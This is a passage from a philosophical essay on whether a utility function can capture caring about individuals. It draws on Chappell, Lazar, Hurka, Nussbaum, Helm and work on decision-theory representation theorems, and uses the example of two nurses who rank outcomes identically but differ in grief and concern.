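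Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake. We treat things as fungible, he says, when we value them only as means. If all I want is to quench my thirst, I won't care if someone swaps my glass of water for an identical one. If I had some strange desire for that particular glass, the swap would frustrate it. Connie's indifference shows that she values the victims as means to the total. He calls them "constitutive means" because they are parts of the total, unlike money, which is a means to a meal because it lets you buy one.

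Indifference is sometimes the right response. Chappell doesn't mind whether he gets a massage for his left foot or his right, if both would be equally pleasant, because he wants that kind of pleasure and either massage would provide it. He is also indifferent between two equally good ways of saving the same painting. But he thinks ambivalence is the fitting response to a choice between a great painting and an equally great sculpture, because he values each for itself and would be torn between equally strong reasons.

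He concludes that utilitarians should hold what he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism. A token is a particular instance, as opposed to a type. On this view, Bob's happiness and Sally's happiness are separate goods, even though they are of the same type and count equally. Connie holds the token-monistic version, on which only the total is good in itself. A token-pluralist may still harm one person to give another a larger benefit, but the benefit outweighs the harm without cancelling it. If you invest $5 and get back $10, there is nothing to regret about the $5, but if you let Bob suffer so that Sally can avoid something worse, you have reason to regret it for Bob's sake.

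Like the museum's two paintings, Bob's happiness and Sally's can therefore be commensurable without being fungible. *The Separateness of Persons* (Chappell 2012), a blog post, gives an early version of this argument. One reader suggested that people mistakenly imagine converting each value into the common measure, like foreign currency, when the values only need to correlate with it. Chappell agreed, because conversion would lose the information about whether the values were distinct.

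Ambivalence also differs from having incomplete preferences. Ana at the clinic, torn between Rex and Fido, was unmoved by a $10 discount. Chappell accepts that resisting a small inducement is often appropriate but says that being torn doesn't require it. Someone may recognise that two exactly equal values each have separate force and still choose between them because of the slightest inducement. Petra does this when she gives Bea the antidote because of the backache.

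Another reader asked about doctors, who often try to stay detached from their patients. Chappell replied that a calm person can still have a separate, "cool" desire for each patient's good. This seems right, but it means we can't measure how much people care by how upset they look. A surgeon who shows no emotion during an operation may think for years about a patient who died.

Chappell's main claim is about which attitude people ought to have, but the example of the nurses depends only on the weaker claim that both are possible. If they are, we can't tell from Connie's ranking which nurse she is, even if she is making no moral mistake.

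### People one has never heard of

Chappell raises a difficulty for his own view. A utilitarian can't have a separate desire for the welfare of Harry, a man she has never heard of, because she has no way of thinking about him in particular. Yet she wouldn't help her neighbour Jones if that would harm some unknown person more than it helped Jones. So she seems to need a general desire for the welfare of everyone she doesn't know, which looks rather like Connie's attitude.

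He answers that this general desire is a placeholder. She knows that Harry, whoever he is, matters in his own right, and she would want his welfare in particular if she knew about him. This fairly describes how decent people think about strangers, but it makes the difference between the nurses smaller. If Petra hears that an epidemic has killed 40 people in a distant town, she may react the same way as Tess, though they would react differently if they saw the photographs.

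The placeholder doesn't work for people who may never exist, since there is nobody for it to stand for. Chappell suggests we can still have separate desires about them. He might want Bill to have a happy child and also want Max to have one, and be ambivalent if only one of them could. He is less sure this extends to whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl. Indifference may be the only sensible response there, but he points out that others besides utilitarians would have to accept this.

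Either way, a desire for Harry's welfare involves much less than Ana's care for Rex. Chappell describes a separate desire for each person's good. Someone could in principle have such desires for millions of people, but nobody can worry about millions of people individually.

### Lazar's objections

In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar (2019) doubts that an attitude like Connie's is coherent. He argues that total welfare consists of individuals' welfare, so if the total is valuable in itself, each individual's welfare must be too. On this view, treating people's welfare as completely fungible would be a conceptual mistake, and critics of utilitarianism can't have meant to accuse utilitarians of that.

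Chappell (2018) replies in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that we can care about a whole without having any basic concern for its parts. He wants pleasant massages in general, and it would be bizarre for him to have a separate basic desire for each possible massage. Similarly, a miser may love his fortune without caring about any particular coin in it.

Chappell seems right about the psychology. But Lazar's point is about value, and Chappell connects the two by assuming that something is good in itself if it is fitting to desire it for itself, and that this is what "good in itself" means. A philosopher who rejected this assumption could agree with Lazar that the total can't be valuable unless its parts are. Tess could still exist, even if she was confused about value.

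Lazar also objects that attitudes are irrelevant. He says that when philosophers accuse utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons, they mean that utilitarians are wrong about what we ought to do. We shouldn't make one person worse off just because someone else would gain slightly more. On this view Petra is no better than Tess, because she too would take 50 from Abe to give Bea 51.

Lazar illustrates the objection with the manager of a nature reserve who has to cull some kangaroos so that the rest don't starve. He thinks this trade-off is completely defensible, because kangaroos don't have the moral status of humans, but that it would be extraordinarily callous to feel no ambivalence about it. So ambivalence can be appropriate even when it is permissible to trade one individual's welfare for another's. Chappell (2018) answers in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*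 that if each kangaroo's death is regrettable, then each kangaroo matters as an individual, and a rule against sacrificing individuals must rest on something else.

Both philosophers think there is an important difference between a callous manager and a troubled one, even if the two cull exactly the same kangaroos. That agreement is what matters for comparing the nurses, whichever philosopher is right about that rule.

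Lazar's final point could apply to Petra more directly. Someone can care about the welfare of two men, Gareth and Geraint, without caring about the men themselves. Lazar argues that valuing them unconditionally requires accepting that they can affect what one ought to do in ways that don't depend on how much welfare is at stake. This resembles Cohen's complaint about treating valuable things as containers for value. Chappell could reply that Petra wants Abe to be well because it is good for Abe, which is different from wanting there to be a well person in his bed. But if Lazar is right, valuing people properly requires refusing some trades that Petra would make. Her ranking would then be evidence that she doesn't value her patients as she should, though it still wouldn't distinguish her from Tess.

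### Whether separate concerns must add up

Chappell (2025) argues in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that caring about each person limits how someone can rank outcomes. If I want a walk today and a chocolate dessert tomorrow, each for its own sake, I would rather have both than only one. If I stop wanting fudge once I have had chocolate, perhaps I only wanted something tasty. In the same way, he says, someone who independently wants each of five people to live must mind five deaths more than one. He is arguing against philosophers who point out that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as bad.

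Chappell compares Aggregating Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Generic Jim, who wants only that the worst-off person be as well off as possible. For Abe and Bea, Jim's utility would be the lower of their two welfare levels. If Abe's welfare is 10 and Bea's is 40, Jim doesn't care whether Bea's rises to 50 or falls to 20. Chappell says that Jim stops caring about someone's suffering once he finds somebody worse off.

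This is a good objection to Jim, and it shows that a ranking can be evidence that someone doesn't care about a particular person. It doesn't show that everyone who cares about two people must add their welfare together. Chappell thinks we fail to value people separately if one person's presence makes another's life count for less. But a mother who gives more weight to the child having a harder time doesn't seem to care less about her other child, as long as she still wants the other child to do well. Adding isn't enough for caring either, since Tess also adds people's welfare together.

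### Regret about a lesser good

Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams held that we can reasonably regret a rejected option only when it contained a different kind of good. On their view, Petra's grief would be evidence that no single scale measured her patients' welfare. Hurka (1996) argues that such regret requires only two different instances of a good, even of the same kind.

Hooker (1996) explains the argument with two cases. If you can give someone one pleasure or that pleasure plus another, and you give both, you have nothing to regret, because what you passed up is included in what you chose. But if you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, and you choose the ten, the first person's five units are not part of the second person's ten. So you can regret that the first person went without, even if pleasure is the only good.

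Hurka bases this on a more general view that our feelings about good things should be proportional to how good they are. We should be more pleased about the greater good we chose than sorry about the lesser one we gave up, but still somewhat sorry. McIntyre (1996) thinks this requires too much regret, since someone who has just chosen one holiday out of ten would have to regret giving up the other nine. The view also seems to require too little grief. It implies that if Petra saved Bea and Bea's backache went away too, Petra should feel slightly more pleased than sad about the night as a whole, yet it would be strange to criticise her if she didn't.

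McIntyre also asks in what respect the lesser option was better. If a novel gave you more pleasure than a book of short stories would have, and pleasure is all that counts, it isn't clear what you missed by not reading the stories. For cases with two people, Hurka answers that the other option would have been better for the person who lost out. McIntyre replies that this leaves out part of the relevant information, and Hurka says that someone who regrets losing some knowledge for a greater pleasure also leaves out part of it. Petra's regret doesn't seem to involve any error. She knows that saving Abe would have been no better overall, and she regrets that he died.

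Stocker (1996) agrees that such regret is rational but denies that there is only one kind of good in these cases. He thinks each person is a separate source of value, but that a difference in place alone doesn't matter. If he would have had exactly the same pleasure from watching *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street as at one on 83rd Street, he can't rationally regret seeing it at one rather than the other. He also argues that a theory treats different people's pleasures as different goods if it tells us to care who gets them. Hurka thinks we can explain a concern for distribution more simply, by counting equality as a second good alongside pleasure.

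Much of the two philosophers' disagreement is about how to count values. Both agree that one person's loss can remain regrettable even when someone else gains more of the same thing.

But Hurka's condition seems too generous. He thinks we can rationally regret missing a smaller pleasure at one time when we have chosen a larger one at another. Chappell imagines having a mild headache today, expecting a similar one tomorrow, and having only one pill. He thinks he should be indifferent about which of the two headaches to treat. Lazar disagrees about some cases within a single life. He gets up in the night to housetrain his Labrador, and he thinks the later benefit justifies his lost sleep but doesn't cancel it. Chappell accepts that real conflicts can occur within one life, as when someone gives up art to become a human rights lawyer. Whether two instances call for ambivalence therefore depends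 on whether the person has reason to care about each for itself, which we can't settle just by counting instances.

Regret also differs from grief. McIntyre points out that we regret things connected with our own choices and merely deplore other misfortunes. If Abe had died before Petra's shift began, she would have had nothing to regret, but she could still have grieved for him.

### Love and grief in a world of one value

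In the 1980s, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that if we really believed all valuable things were alike in kind and differed only in quantity, we would have different emotions. She was writing about Plato's *Symposium*, in which a lover learns to see the same beauty in one body, in other bodies, and then in laws and sciences. Nussbaum asked what it would be like to see in a lover's body the same beauty as in a mathematical proof, only more or less of it. Someone who saw the world this way would have less reason to fear losing any one person, and less reason to grieve afterwards, because more of the same would always be available elsewhere.

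This seems true of someone who thinks of value as a single substance that people and proofs contain. But that belief is much stronger than the belief that lovers and proofs can be placed on a common scale. Petra can put her patients' welfare on one scale without thinking that the scale measures what she loves about them. Nussbaum's argument is therefore a better objection to treating people as fungible than to having a utility function.

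Bennett Helm's *Emotional Reason* (2001) describes caring as a pattern of emotions that share a single focus and depend on one another, which helps to explain what a preference ranking leaves out. When Ana is afraid that an X-ray will show damage to Rex's hips, her fear commits her to feeling relieved if the X-ray is clear, sad if it isn't, and pleased if he later runs up the stairs. If she dreaded the result and then felt nothing when the vet told her, we would wonder whether she had been afraid for Rex at all, or perhaps only about the bill.

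Helm treats these as rational commitments, so a missing emotion is a kind of lapse, though one lapse doesn't show that a person doesn't care. A person who cares about something must also be vigilant on its behalf and ready to act. Ana notices when Rex is slow to get up, and she starts moving the rug before she has thought about it. Helm says a thing has "import" for someone when it is worthy of her attention and action, and he thinks it has import for her because it is the focus of such a pattern.

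For the nurses, this means Tess needn't be cold. She may care passionately about total welfare, lie awake when it falls and celebrate when it rises. She and Petra differ in the focus of their emotions. When Abe dies and Bea lives, Petra's fear for Abe turns to grief and her fear for Bea turns to relief. Tess feared for the total, which turned out no worse than she expected with only one dose available.

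A ranking may lose so much because a preference compares one complete outcome with another, while grief and relief respond to things within a single outcome. To rank the outcomes, we need to know how Petra's concerns balance, but we can't recover the concerns from that balance.

### Three senses of "represent"

Saying that a utility function represents Ana might mean that it reproduces her past choices or, more strongly, that it predicts her choices in new situations. It might also mean that the function describes the state of mind that leads her to choose. People often move from one of these meanings to another without noticing.

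The function a + b reproduces both nurses' choices. Whether it predicts their future choices depends on how similar the new situations are to the old ones. If we have seen the nurses choose between treatments, we can probably predict how they will respond to an unfamiliar gamble with the same two patients. But suppose someone offers to replace Abe with Cal, a healthier stranger. The function has no term for Cal. Tess would presumably count his welfare in the total, and Petra might not accept him as a replacement at any level of health. We would have to extend the function differently for each nurse, and we couldn't work out how from their past choices.

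Chappell gives another example of people who choose alike until they learn something new. One person wants to relieve Bob's pain because it is bad for Bob, and another just wants less pain in the world. Both give him the same painkillers. If they became convinced that some pain was good for Bob in itself, only the second would still want to get rid of it. Knowing why people make their choices can therefore help us predict them. But even if the two nurses agreed about Cal and every other new case, only Petra would grieve for Abe.

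The theorems of decision theory don't establish that a utility function describes anyone's state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has the same preferences as a possible expected-utility maximizer with certain beliefs and desires, but need not have those beliefs and desires. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't a human teller.

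Meacham and Weisberg's main example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem continues to assign him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. One might object that such a mind is impossible because desires and choices can't differ so completely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this assumes a connection between desire and choice that the theorem doesn't establish.

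The nurses are a less extreme case, because their choices match their desires perfectly. Tess acts on one desire and Petra on two, but the theorem yields the same utility function for both.

Meacham and Weisberg also argue that people's beliefs and desires have too many other effects for us to infer them from preferences. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. Fear can interfere with what people do, and beliefs can cause fear or anger as well as action. Meacham and Weisberg would rather start from our ordinary ideas of confidence and desire and let psychologists work out what confidence and desire are. That approach would suit caring too, since we already recognise caring by people's grief and worry as well as their choices.

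Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers usually treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists usually treat them as mere representations of preferences. On the economists' reading, the nurses have the same utilities by definition, so the theory can't be used to predict which of them will grieve. This limitation doesn't matter to an economist who only wants to know how much antidote they will order.

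On the philosophers' reading, utilities measure how strongly people want things. This describes Petra better, but the utility of a whole outcome would still measure only how much she wants that outcome overall. It wouldn't show that she has two desires. We could write one function for her desire about Abe and another for her desire about Bea, and say that she ranks outcomes by their sum. This would describe her more accurately, but we couldn't learn from her choices that it was true of her and not of Tess.

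Measuring utility in the brain might not distinguish Petra from Tess. *The futile search for true utility* (2013) reports that some people believe particular brain areas literally compute utility, and expresses doubt that economists should base decision theory on such a quantity. Even if researchers found an area that became more active as a + b increased, they might find it in both nurses. To tell the two apart, they would need evidence about each nurse's concern for each patient.

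Okasha concludes that the psychological reading is better for describing people, but that we need the economists' reading when we use the theory to say how people ought to choose. This is attractive in the nurses' case because we can advise them both to avoid inconsistent choices without knowing what either feels. But the advice would not tell us whether Petra ought to grieve, and if Chappell is right about Connie, that is also a question about how people ought to be.

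### Writing grief into the outcome

A defender of expected-utility theory may reply that an outcome is supposed to include everything that matters to the agent. If Ana's grief matters, we can include it in the outcome, just as we included which dog was sleeping in her doorway.

Suppose Ana's utility is 100 with Rex and 20 if she loses him and grieves, and each $1,000 adds 1. We also need a number for losing him without grieving. If it is 30, she would pay up to $10,000 for a pill that prevented the grief. If it is 15, she would take the pill only if someone paid her at least $5,000. Many bereaved people might well refuse the pill because they would think it a betrayal to feel nothing.

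Either number represents only how Ana ranks grieving against not grieving. A widower who feels nothing when his wife dies, and is horrified at himself, may also rank grief above numbness, so he could have the same utilities as a man who is grieving deeply.

The reply also risks getting the explanation backwards. If Ana wanted to keep Rex only because losing him would make her miserable, a pill that reliably relieved the misery would remove her reason for keeping him. But she grieves because Rex is gone, and she would want him back even if she could take the pill. The numbers can represent this only if most of the difference between 100 and 20 comes from Rex's absence rather than her misery. Her grief then adds very little to the explanation of her choices, and the numbers would be much the same if she never grieved.

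Suppose the description of each outcome now includes how both nurses feel, but neither nurse cares about her own feelings when her patients' lives are at stake. Both still rank outcomes by a + b. Petra expects to grieve if Abe dies, and Tess doesn't expect to, so full models of the two nurses would contain different probabilities. But Petra's model would include her grief as something she predicts, just as it might include tomorrow's weather. She might even predict it wrongly, since plenty of people have been surprised by how much they minded a death.

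The defender is right that a description of the outcomes can mention grief. An economist who knew Petra well could write down exactly what she would feel after each choice, but he would have learned this by knowing her and couldn't have worked it out from her ranking.

Attention is harder to include, because much of it comes before the choice. We can treat some attention as an option to weigh, such as whether Ana checks Rex's paws after every walk and how much time she spends on it. A kennel worker who earned a bonus for every healthy dog might check paws just as often. But Ana also hears Rex's claws slipping on the stairs while she is on the phone to her brother, and she didn't choose to listen for them. When she hangs up, it occurs to her to carpet the stairs. Her utility function would rank carpeted stairs above bare ones even if she had never noticed the sound or thought of carpet.
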